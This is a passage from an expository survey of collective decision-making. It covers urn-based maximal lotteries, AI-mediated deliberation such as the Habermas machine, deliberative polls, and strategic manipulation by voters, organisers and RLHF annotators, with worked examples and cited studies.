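The first part comes from the comparisons, and the second from the random relabelling, which pulls the urn towards an equal mix.

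Suppose the nine voters start with equal shares of A, B and C and no mutation. The chance of drawing one C and one B is 2/9. C wins that comparison six times in nine and loses three, so it gains 2/9 × 3/9 = 6/81 of a ball on average. The chance of drawing one C and one A is also 2/9, and C wins by five to four, which adds 2/9 × 1/9 = 2/81. C therefore gains 8/81 of a ball per round, or about one ball every ten rounds, and A loses the same amount. B stays level at first because it gains 6/81 from A and loses 6/81 to C. As A becomes rarer, B gains less from it and starts to shrink too.

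Relabelling the losing ball lets the urn build up a record of earlier answers. If voters put both balls back unchanged, C would win only 38% of rounds, B 33% and A 28%, however long the process ran.

Without mutation, every label except one would eventually disappear, and even the best alternative could be lost by chance. When there is a majority cycle and the urn is very large, a little mutation also makes the shares of the three alternatives spiral in toward the maximal lottery, instead of circling around it without getting closer.

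Mutation keeps a small share of the balls labelled with losing options. For the nine voters and a mutation rate of 2%, the formula balances when about 96% of the balls are labelled C, 3% A and 1% B. A has more balls than B, even though B beats A head to head, because C beats A only narrowly and so replaces A's balls slowly.

In their main theorem, Brandl and Brandt prove that the urn can get as close to a maximal lottery as the group likes, for as large a share of the rounds as it likes, if the group first chooses a low enough mutation rate and then a large enough urn for that rate. The chance of missing this target falls exponentially with the number of rounds. If the mutation rate is too low for the size of the urn, all the balls end up with the same label, which may be the wrong one, and stay that way for a long time.

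### What the urn asks of people

Each round takes only one comparison, and many people never have to answer. Brandl and Brandt simulated 900 voters with three alternatives, one of which, the Condorcet winner, beat each of the others by 600 to 300. They used 50 balls and a mutation rate of 2%. From round 177 onwards, at least 90% of the balls carried the Condorcet winner's label in all but three rounds. By round 177, only 160 voters had answered a question. The process could have gone exactly the same way with nine million voters in the same proportions.

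The urn also adjusts when the group changes. Suppose voters 8 and 9 leave. Among the remaining seven, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 4 to 3. The maximal lottery now gives each alternative an equal chance, and the urn, which was nearly all C, will drift back towards an equal mix. If the group relied on the nine stored ballots instead, C would keep winning until someone removed the two that were out of date.

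The procedure doesn't need a central authority that knows everybody's ranking. People can watch the draws. For more privacy, a voter can draw unobserved, announce only the winner and return two balls with its label, so nobody else learns which alternative lost.

The early decisions can be poor, though. In the first round, starting from an equal mix, the nine voters have a 28% chance of choosing A, even though A would lose a majority vote against either rival. That may be tolerable when choosing one week's restaurant, but not for a committee that has one post to fill. Brandl and Brandt point out that a group can run the urn for a while before drawing any decisions from it, which helps if people are willing to answer questions that don't yet count.

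Close or cyclical contests can also require far more balls and answers. For a three-way majority cycle, Brandl and Brandt's simulation used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds, or more than 500 comparisons for each of the 900 voters. Another, with four alternatives, used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds, or about 11,000 comparisons each. They made these runs long enough to show the averages settling, so a group might need fewer comparisons. Still, people would not put up with anywhere near that many, and a static form that collected all 900 rankings would give the exact lottery immediately.

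Voters are also sure to do best by answering honestly only if they ignore later rounds, since each answer changes the urn.

### A separate urn for each kind of user

Online services can collect millions of comparisons more easily than committees can, and they don't have to give everyone the same result. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) adapts the urn to recommender systems and language models by replacing it with a neural network. The network takes a description of a user, such as past behaviour or demographic data, and returns the number of balls that each alternative should have for similar users.

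At each step, the system picks a user, draws two alternatives in proportion to these numbers and asks which one the user prefers. It then calculates the urn with one ball relabelled and adjusts the network slightly towards that result. Since one network produces all the urns, one user's answer can also shift the urns of similar users. Strong alternatives come up more often as training goes on, so people spend less time comparing options that have already done badly. The goal is a maximal lottery for each kind of user, whereas ordinary RLHF learns a single Borda-like ranking from everyone's pooled answers.

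When a group's preferences form a cycle, the neural urn oscillates, but its average over time settles. Heymann therefore adds a "distillation" step, which averages out the swings by training a second network on the urn's past states.

The tests used artificial data in which users and alternatives were points on a plane, and each user preferred whichever alternative was closer. The system received only the grid square each user was in, so it couldn't distinguish between users with different tastes in the same square. In five runs, it won 50% of comparisons against the exact maximal lottery for each square, which is the best any method can do against that opponent. It won between 62% and 78% against Borda winners. Heymann doesn't specify whether those Borda winners were also chosen separately for each square. If they weren't, some of the advantage may come from treating users in different squares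 differently rather than from the change of voting rule.

The network chose from a short fixed list of alternatives, whereas a language model can produce any text. Heymann leaves larger tests to future work. Recommender systems raise another difficulty because companies often judge them by short-term use, which Heymann notes may not match what people choose in a direct comparison.

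## What does discussion add to voting?

People who revise their ballots after seeing a tally learn how others voted, but not why or how much they care. They can learn both through discussion, which might help a group in two ways. It can reveal how strongly people feel, so the group chooses better even if nobody changes their mind, and it can change what people prefer. Theorists have studied the first effect mainly by proving bounds, while most of the evidence for the second comes from surveying people before and after discussion.

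### Revealing how strongly people feel

Suppose two candidates stand at 0 and 2 on a line, and each voter wants the winner to be as close as possible to their own position. Half the voters are at 0, and the other half are just past 1, so they prefer the candidate at 2. The vote is tied, and the tie-break may elect the candidate at 2. Voters would then be about 1.5 away from the winner on average, three times as far as if the candidate at 0 had won.

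Distortion measured by distances captures this kind of loss. Distances are costs, so the ratio is the other way up from the one for utilities:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup\frac{\sum_v d(v,\text{winner})}{\min_x \sum_v d(v,x)}$$

Here d(v, x) is the distance between voter v and candidate x, and the worst case covers all positions consistent with the ballots. The distances can represent political disagreement, as long as the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

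With ballots alone, no deterministic voting rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose two candidates are at 0 and 2 on a line, the ballots show a tie, and the rule elects the candidate at 0. Half the voters might be at 2, with the rest near 1 but slightly closer to 0. The total distance from the voters to the winner would then be about three times what it would have been if the candidate at 2 had won.

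Discussion could distinguish the two situations. If each voter at 0 is paired with a voter at 1, their joint distance is 0 + 1 = 1 to the candidate at 0 and 2 + 1 = 3 to the candidate at 2. If pairs choose the candidate that minimises their joint distance, they all choose the one at 0. The voter at 1 hardly cares which candidate wins, so they give way to the voter at 0, who cares a lot.

Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) study a procedure built from such conversations in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*. An organiser draws many small groups at random and gives each one two candidates to compare. Copeland's rule then elects the candidate that wins the most head-to-head contests. In the example, a random pair picks the candidate at 2 only if both members come from the middle, which happens one time in four. For groups of three, it happens one time in eight.

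Discussion in random pairs can still elect the worse candidate. Suppose one candidate and 70% of voters are at 0, and the other candidate and 30% of voters are at 2. A pair with one voter from each position is tied, because its combined distance to either candidate is 2. If all these ties go to the candidate at 2, that candidate wins 51% of random pairs, even though the voters' total distance to that candidate is 2.3 times their total distance to the other.

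In *Deliberation via Matching*, Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026) pair only people who disagree, with one partner each. In their version for two candidates, everyone's own vote still counts, and each pair adds one vote for the candidate it settles on. If 100 voters split 70 to 30, then 30 pairs talk. Even if every pair chooses the candidate who started with 30 votes, that candidate still loses by 70 votes to 60.

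Matching can also overturn a narrow majority. C beats A by 5 to 4 among the nine voters, which would lead to four conversations. If A's supporters won three of them, A would lead by 7 to 6.

With two candidates, matching lowers the distortion from 3 to 2. Let s be the winner's votes, including those from pairs, divided by the number of voters. Munagala and colleagues show that the winner's total distance is at most 2/s − 1 times the best possible. Without discussion, a candidate can win with half the votes, so s can be 1/2 and the bound is 3. With matching, s is at least 2/3, so the bound is 2.

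No deterministic rule that uses only the ballots and the pairs' choices can guarantee a total distance below twice the minimum. Suppose two voters prefer the candidate at 0, a third prefers the candidate at 2, and every pair that disagrees picks the candidate at 2. These results fit two arrangements, both with the third voter at 2. If the first two voters are at 0 and ties go to the candidate at 2, electing that candidate doubles the total distance. If the first two are instead very slightly closer to 0 than to 2, electing the candidate at 0 nearly doubles it.

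The results change when there are more candidates. All the bounds in the table are for rules that don't use chance.

| Procedure | Candidates | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule using complete rankings, no discussion | Two or more | 3 |
| Best rule using only head-to-head votes, no discussion | Three or more | Between 3.11 and 3.93 |
| Copeland's rule with random pairs | Three or more | 4.414 |
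| Copeland's rule with random groups of three | Three or more | At most 2.78 |
| Matched pairs | Two | 2 |
| Matched pairs | Three or more | 3 |

With three or more candidates, discussion in matched pairs does as well as the best rule for counting complete rankings, but no better. It needs only head-to-head comparisons, which are easier for voters than long rankings. Discussion in groups of three does better than any rule that relies on ballots alone. As groups grow, the distortion approaches 1, and the group size needed to reach a given distortion doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

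In the full matching procedure, each voter has up to one conversation for every pair of candidates, which means up to 10 conversations if there are five candidates and 45 if there are ten. An organiser can avoid most of these conversations by sampling voters. The sample size needed depends on the number of candidates, not the size of the electorate, so in a large electorate a voter will usually have at most one conversation.

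These theorems assume idealised conversations in which a pair or group finds the option with the smallest joint distance. This requires people to show how much they care and to take one another into account. Goel and colleagues also analyse a model in which stronger feelings make a side more likely to win but don't guarantee it. The bound in that model is 3.35 for pairs, 2.31 for groups of three and 1.91 for groups of four. The guarantees get worse if the outcome depends less on how strongly people feel.

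### Changing what people prefer

A one-time survey can record opinions that people don't really have. When pollsters asked Americans about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, between 20% and 40% gave an opinion, as Mendelson, Siu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*. Deliberative polls try to find out what people would think if they could consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. The participants then take the survey again.

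Mendelson and colleagues held such a poll about antibiotic resistance in six middle-income countries in 2024. They randomly assigned 2,419 people to about ten hours of deliberation over two days or to a control group that only filled in the surveys. Deliberation significantly increased support for three-quarters of the 45 proposals, and support passed 90% for two-thirds. Because the groups were randomly assigned, the results are good evidence that taking part changed people's answers. But participants also read briefings and heard experts, so the poll can't show how much of the change came from talking to one another. Some proposals, such as clean water for everyone, were unlikely to meet much opposition.

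Deliberation can change which alternative wins. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared people's rankings before and after nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to whether Australia should become a republic. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues.

After discussion, more people saw the alternatives as lying along the same line, but they didn't generally move towards the same answer. There were only four issues on which their first choices became more concentrated.

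Participants choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and costs the most. If they judge the options by this trade-off, someone who likes coal best will rank gas second and wind last, and someone who likes wind best will do the reverse. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed in a single left-to-right order in which every person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

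Single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. If an odd number of voters line up in order of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any alternative to its right, because the middle voter and everyone to their left prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for alternatives to its left, so it is the Condorcet winner. In the three-voter cycle described earlier, every alternative comes last on somebody's ballot. That can't happen with single-peaked preferences, because nobody puts the middle alternative last.

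A group can nearly fit this pattern. With the order A, C, B, eight of the nine voters have single-peaked preferences. The exception is voter 6, who ranks B first and C last. List and colleagues calculated the share of people with single-peaked preferences on each issue, using the order that fitted the most people.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
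|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because with strict preferences the share can't fall below two-thirds for three alternatives but can be as low as a third for four. The high-attention issues all had three alternatives. After a rough correction for this, there are still clear increases only on the less familiar issues. On a familiar issue like the British monarchy, people had probably already heard most of the arguments.

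Learning seems to explain part of the change. Where the researchers could measure knowledge, participants' scores on factual questions rose by an average of 22 percentage points. The share with single-peaked preferences rose by 14.7 points among those who finished with the most knowledge and by 5.2 points among the less knowledgeable. On the high-attention issues, that second group's share fell by 10.6 points.

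The benefit is smaller for a group that would never have had a cycle, and some political scientists think cycles are rare in practice. Agreeing to place the options on a single line can also leave out people who think the dispute is about something else, such as local jobs in a debate framed as cost against pollution.

### Discussion in large groups

A weekend of discussion for several hundred people is expensive, and a whole town can't talk in one room. Polis, a platform for finding statements that opposing groups accept, replaces conversation with short written statements. Participants add statements and vote on other people's, and software groups participants by how they vote.

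Suppose the software finds one cluster of 60 people and another of 40. One statement has the support of 55 people in the large cluster and 5 in the small one. A second has the support of 36 and 24. Both have 60 supporters, but only the second has a majority in each cluster, so it is a better candidate for common ground. However, platforms like Polis depend on votes on separate statements and may miss the reasoning behind them, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

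Language models can also write new statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) collected written opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and used this approach to produce five statements, each meant to represent 20 people. Their procedure looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible and assigns it to the 20 who like it most. It then repeats the search with the rest.

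This guarantees that no group of 20 people would all rate the same statement at, say, 8 or higher while each of them got a statement they rated below 8. If such a group existed, all 20 would still have been available when the procedure assigned a statement to the first of them. It would have found a statement that 20 people rated at least 8 and given it to that person. The guarantee holds only if the language model's answers are perfect.

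Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched each person to one. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), has GPT-4o write several candidate statements at each step and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters. But participants write once and never respond to one another, so this is closer to static aggregation of free text than to discussion.

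The Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does let people respond. It tries to write a single statement that a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK, typically in groups of five. A round takes about 15 minutes:

- Each person privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
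- One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
- A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising statements. The rule prevents near-copies from splitting the vote.
- Participants rank the selected statements and privately criticise the winner.
- The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and participants rank those too.

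The simulated election resembles virtual democracy, except that participants see what the models chose and can object before the process ends.

In one experiment, the researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group to write statements and offered a bonus for successful ones. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

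The criticisms helped. Across three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply like a statement more after working on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, but only some of the new statements took them into account. Participants ranked those statements higher than the ones that didn't.

The process also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions, but it did seem to increase after rounds in which a human mediator's statement won. This suggests that the benefit comes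 from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Evidence that views changed was weaker on three other questions, and views on Brexit didn't change.

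More recent trials have tested AI in live conversations, so they don't replicate these experiments. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among charities. In the study that included groups without a facilitator (675 participants), AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, although participants preferred it.

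AI facilitators may be more useful when each person knows something the others don't. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one, while human facilitators produced no significant increase. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that an AI facilitator addressing the whole group was best at bringing out information about the strongest candidate. A facilitator can help a group share facts without helping it reach agreement, or the reverse.

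### Writing an AI company's rules in public

Some AI companies train models to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles through Polis. They then trained a language model on a constitution based on the results. The public could influence the model's general rules without comparing thousands of pairs of responses.

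Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself the result of aggregating preferences, and that somebody still has to decide what happens when its principles conflict. People might approve both "respect privacy" and "help parents protect their children", but those votes wouldn't determine how a model should answer a parent who wants to read a teenager's messages. Participants could discuss cases like that before voting, but developers would still have to interpret the result in situations nobody discussed.

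In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to contribute to decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They argue that the projects shared mostly unstated assumptions and encourage other forms of participation that might come from outside the technology industry. A company that chooses the questions and the method keeps a good deal of control even if it accepts every answer.

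### Social pressure and the power of the mediator

People may agree with a group just to fit in. Goel and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which conformity began to appear in groups of around five, and organisational research suggesting that people become less candid in groups larger than eight. This is one reason for the interest in groups of two or three. Deliberative polls collect final opinions in confidential questionnaires and don't ask for a joint verdict. First choices in these polls often became more spread out, which suggests that pressure to conform wasn't the main influence.

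Conformity is a more serious concern with the Habermas machine because it is designed to produce agreement. Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Participants wrote in private, which removes the pressure of speaking in front of others, but they could still infer the majority's view from the group statement. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved further towards the majority after seeing more statements that favoured it. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, but their views received 36% of the weight in the revised statements.

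Confident speakers can dominate even when nobody intends to conform. On the platform Mendelson and colleagues used, software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who hadn't spoken. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' study often said AI facilitators made discussions more inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. Collecting opinions in writing lets everybody contribute, but it favours people who write well. A model may also predict some people's preferences more accurately than others'.

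Discussion attracts people who have spare time and like arguing. Deliberative polls reduce this self-selection by recruiting random samples and paying participants. Mendelson and colleagues paid $75 to $100 and offered extra money for childcare or equipment. People can still decline, and AI may give them a new reason to. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, reports an "AI penalty" in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part when AI was involved. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since reading and replying takes time, but people then lose the chance to learn and change their minds by taking part in the conversation themselves.

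Whoever runs a discussion can influence the result by choosing the questions, summaries and candidate statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes another concern, raised by Volpe, that a mediator's pursuit of consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider it fair. A high endorsement score therefore doesn't prove that people agree on the issue. It may also go to a vague statement that pleases everyone without helping the group decide.

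Tessler and colleagues checked whether statements that leaned to one side pulled opinions in that direction, and found no evidence that they did. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, in a letter summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, suggest that people might still defer to a machine because it seems neutral, and that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand how it works.

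The live trials by Parisi and colleagues give some reason for concern. In an exploratory analysis, AI facilitators shifted the share of money that groups gave to particular charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, though overall agreement hardly changed. Participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where facilitators had this influence.

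## Which approach is easier to manipulate, and by whom?

A facilitator can shift a group's decision without anyone misstating a preference. Voters can also shift it by misstating their own. In the nine-voter plurality vote, voter 4 can change the winner from A, their last choice, to C, their second choice, by voting for C instead of their favorite, B, as in the first step of the iterative voting example.

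A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain like this, whatever the other voters do. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that almost no voting rule passes this test. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that meets three conditions:

- It accepts every possible ranking from every voter.
- It names exactly one winner and doesn't use chance.
- At least three alternatives can win under it.

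The only strategyproof rules of this type are dictatorships, which always elect the favourite of one fixed voter.

The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying in some profile. Under the Borda count, none of the nine voters can gain by lying alone. If voters 4 and 5 both moved C to last place to try to elect B, all three alternatives would tie at 9 points, and A, their real last choice, would win the alphabetical tie-break. If voter 1 had not voted, however, C would lead B by only 10 points to 9. Voter 4 could then elect B by moving C to last place, because B and C would tie at 9 and B comes first alphabetically.

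Rules that produce a complete group ranking can also be manipulated. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that treat all voters equally and follow any preference that everyone shares. With five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, none of these rules is strategyproof. The same is true for four alternatives if the number of voters is a multiple of four.

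### Static rules that resist lying

One way around the theorem is to limit what people may prefer. If everybody's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, the group can ask each person for their favourite and choose the median. Suppose three people want a room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. The average is 21, and the person who wants 18 could bring it down to 20 by asking for 15. The median is 20, and that person can change it only by asking for more than 20, which would move it further from 18. This protection goes back to a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin. Hao and Duan (2026) point out in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that it also works against groups who coordinate their lies.

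With the order A, C, B, the median favourite of the nine voters is C. Voter 6, who likes B best and C least, doesn't fit this order and might want to pretend to prefer A. One vote isn't enough to move the median here, but it could be in a closer contest, so the guarantee against manipulation depends on every voter fitting the order.

Drawing one ballot at random and following it also removes the incentive to vote dishonestly. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case an honest ballot is the best one to have cast. But in the nine-voter example, A, B and C would each win a third of the time, even though A loses to both of the others head to head.

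Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on real answers, as a share of the best achievable improvement over a coin toss. Following a random participant lost 15.7% of that improvement for kidney allocation, 26.0% for language model responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for the Moral Machine dilemmas. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In theory it has no limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes.

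Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that some less random rules are strategyproof when a system makes a series of choices between two options. The group can take a majority vote on each choice, and people can't exaggerate because a vote shows only which option they prefer. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, since Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a person's total welfare is the sum of what each decision is worth to that person.

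A third possible defence is that profitable lies are hard to calculate. For some voting rules, no known method finds them quickly in every large election. But a rule that is hard to manipulate in the worst case may be easy to manipulate in most cases, and a voter with three alternatives has only six rankings to try. Walsh (2009), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, proves that for some rules, finding a profitable lie is easy if a manipulator can change a whole ballot but intractable if they can change only part of it. People who answer one question at a time can usually change only part of it.

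### Lying while the questions are still coming

People who answer one question at a time can also learn more than people who fill in a form. If a chair using adaptive elicitation stops as soon as the winner is certain, a member who is asked a late question knows that the winner is still undecided. *Vote Elicitation* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that this gives voters additional opportunities to manipulate, and that suitable restrictions on the questioning can remove them. A chair who asked everyone the same questions in the same order would reveal nothing, but the process would then be equivalent to a static form.

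Suppose a voter with the ranking B≻C≻A learns that only A and C can still win under the Borda count. The chair then asks, "B or C?" The honest answer is B, but B can't win, so the voter can safely answer C. This moves C to the top of the voter's ballot and gives it a two-point lead over A instead of one.

A voter who has already told the chair that they prefer B to C cannot later report the opposite, because the chair keeps every answer, works out what follows from it and can spot a contradiction. As voters answer more questions, they therefore learn more about the contest but have less freedom to act on what they learn. A voter with a static form can write down any ranking but has to guess how the others will vote. In iterative voting, voters are not bound by their earlier answers and do not have to guess how the others will vote.

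*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) tested how much such lies matter. In its simulated Borda elections, a voting centre repeatedly told one voter which alternatives could still win, then asked that voter to compare two alternatives. The voters' real preferences came from four data sets. Each election had between 4 and 100 voters, and the study ran 800 simulations for every combination of settings.

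The simulated voters lied whenever they could do so safely, which means that the lie might improve the result and couldn't make it worse if everyone else was honest. They also changed as little of their ranking as possible. Naamani-Dery and colleagues prove that a safe lie under the Borda count has three properties:

- It keeps the possible winners in their true order.
- It doesn't bring any two neighbouring possible winners closer together in the ranking.
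- It moves at least one such pair further apart.

These voters therefore always answer honestly when both alternatives in a question can still win, so a "careful" centre asks only such questions until none are left.

| Data set | Rankings | Alternatives | Share of answers that were lies | Elections with a changed winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Courses, 2003 | 146 | 8 | 0.3% | 11% |
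| Courses, 2004 | 153 | 7 | 0.5% | 13% |
| T-shirts | 30 | 11 | 0.3% | 16% |

The share of lies is an average over all the experiments. The last column gives the highest figures, which come from a centre that picked its questions at random and took no precautions.

Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that lying is rare, seldom changes the winner, and poses no great threat. The first column of percentages makes the problem look smaller than it is. An election with 20 voters and ten kinds of sushi has 900 possible comparisons. If the centre asks voters for half of them, a rate of 0.3% means one or two lies per election, and one well-placed lie can decide a close contest. The researchers give the example of a committee filling a post, and few organisations would consider the danger small if lies changed one appointment in ten.

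Real voters could do more or less damage than the simulated ones. The simulated voters knew exactly who could still win, calculated perfectly and took every safe opportunity to manipulate, which few people would do. But they never took risks, planned for later questions or worked together. The simulations covered only the Borda count. Manipulation that changes the winner can raise or lower welfare.

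The study shows that adaptive elicitation is vulnerable to manipulation, but not that it is more vulnerable than a static vote, because it doesn't compare the two. Voters who knew the likely winners before filling in a complete Borda ballot could rank a strong rival last, with no earlier answers to restrict them. That might change the winner more often than the 9% to 16% of the time found in the study.

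The evidence on the careful centre is also less clear than the paper's conclusion that precautions reduce lying but require more questions. When the centre picked questions at random, precautions reduced lying, and on three of the four data sets they also shortened the process. When it used a more efficient method that concentrates on the current leader, precautions didn't significantly change the length of the process or clearly reduce lying. Few of the questions this method would have picked were also safe. An organiser who wants as few lies as possible has to use random questions, which usually take longer.

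### Steering a group that answers honestly

An organiser who chooses the questions can sometimes choose the winner, even if everyone answers truthfully. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) shows this for minimax regret, which provisionally chooses the alternative whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. In an example with nine voters, all three alternatives have the same maximum regret after the voters give their first choices, so the result depends on whom the organiser asks for a second choice.

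| Voters who give a second choice | Maximum regret of A | of B | of C | Provisional choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | C |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | B |
| Only 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | A |

A chair who wants B can ask voters 7 to 9, say that time is short and announce B as the safest choice. To get A instead, the chair only has to ask voter 6 as well. In both cases, every recorded answer is true, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the winner the chair announced.

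Dey proves that this works for a large class of voting rules. A chair who may ask for any comparisons can make an alternative the only minimax-regret choice unless it has the worst score any alternative could have, which under the Borda count means last place on every ballot. In a plurality vote with 100 voters, an alternative with one supporter can beat one with 99 if the chair asks each voter only how the unpopular alternative compares with the ones they like less. Given the answers, all 100 voters might support it, so any other alternative might fall 100 votes short, while the unpopular one can fall at most 98 short.

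The chair can plan this attack easily, but has to know or guess everybody's preferences in advance. That may be realistic for a chair who knows the committee well, or for a company with a good model of each user. The chair also has to stop the questions early. If the group insists on continuing until some alternative has a maximum regret of zero, the order of the questions can affect how long the process takes but not which alternative wins, apart from ties. The group then gives up the option of a quick approximate decision, which is one of the attractions of minimax regret.

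Dey proposes a different safeguard, a minimum number of ballots on which each pair of alternatives must be comparable. This rule makes planning the attack NP-complete for all the common voting rules in the paper. In a small committee, the chair can still try every combination, so the minimum has to be high enough that none of them works. After the nine first choices, each pair is already comparable on six ballots. A minimum of seven doesn't stop a chair who favours A, because asking voters 1, 6 and 7 for their second choices leaves a three-way tie at a regret of 4, which A wins alphabetically. With a minimum of eight, C wins whichever voters the chair picks, but the chair needs at least 15 answers, only three fewer than for complete rankings.

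A chair may also control the order in which a group considers its alternatives. In the three-voter majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the group votes on two alternatives and then puts the winner against the third, whichever one enters last will win, so a chair who wants C can begin with A against B. The order makes no difference for the nine voters if they vote honestly, because C beats both of the others. Naamani-Dery and colleagues note that research on this type of agenda control assumes the organiser already knows everyone's preferences, as Dey's attack does.

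Whoever controls the list of alternatives can manipulate static methods too. In the nine-voter plurality vote, removing B from the ballot elects C by 5 votes to 4, and removing C elects B by 6 to 3. Adding a paraphrase of B gives B the most Borda points, as described earlier. An organiser who prints a form must choose the list before seeing any answers, but one who runs an interactive process can wait for early answers and then propose a "compromise" that divides the leader's support.

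Static aggregation has an advantage in limiting manipulation by the organiser. An organiser who publishes the list, the questions and the rule in advance has less room to adjust the process later. Interactive methods can offer some of the same protection if the organiser publishes how questions will be chosen, or chooses them by a public random draw.

### Annotators who want to steer a model

People who label data for AI systems can also have reasons to lie. Hao and Duan cite research finding that a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers give false answers to screening questions to qualify for better-paid tasks. Other labelers might want to influence the finished model.

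*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who wants a model that maximises the average welfare of annotators with different tastes. It proves that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. In a two-annotator example adapted from the proof, annotator 1 values only brevity in an answer and annotator 2 values only warmth.

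| Style | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 |

If both annotators are honest, style a is worth 1/2 to each and has the higher total. Annotator 1 can instead pretend to dislike warmth as much as annotator 2 likes it. The two reports about warmth cancel out, so the developer trains the model to use style b. Annotator 1 now gets 3/4 and annotator 2 gets nothing.

With more annotators, a single liar can do even more harm. In the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the trained model almost worthless to the group by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the liar, really cares about. The other annotators have no reason to express a view on that feature, so nothing offsets the lie.

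Strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare here as well. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, or 1% for 100 annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof method must either follow one annotator, who may disagree with all the others, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be bad. This is a worst case, and the losses that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured on real preferences were much smaller.

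Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. The developer estimates how much weight each annotator gives to every feature, takes the median for each, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates by preparing for the worst plausible case. Suppose a third annotator joins the example and also cares only about warmth. If the developer averaged the weights, annotator 1 could still change the outcome by claiming to dislike warmth twice as much as before. The median weight on warmth stays at 1 whatever annotator 1 reports, so style a wins.

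Estimation errors mean that the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. If d is the number of features, the loss of welfare is at most on the order of

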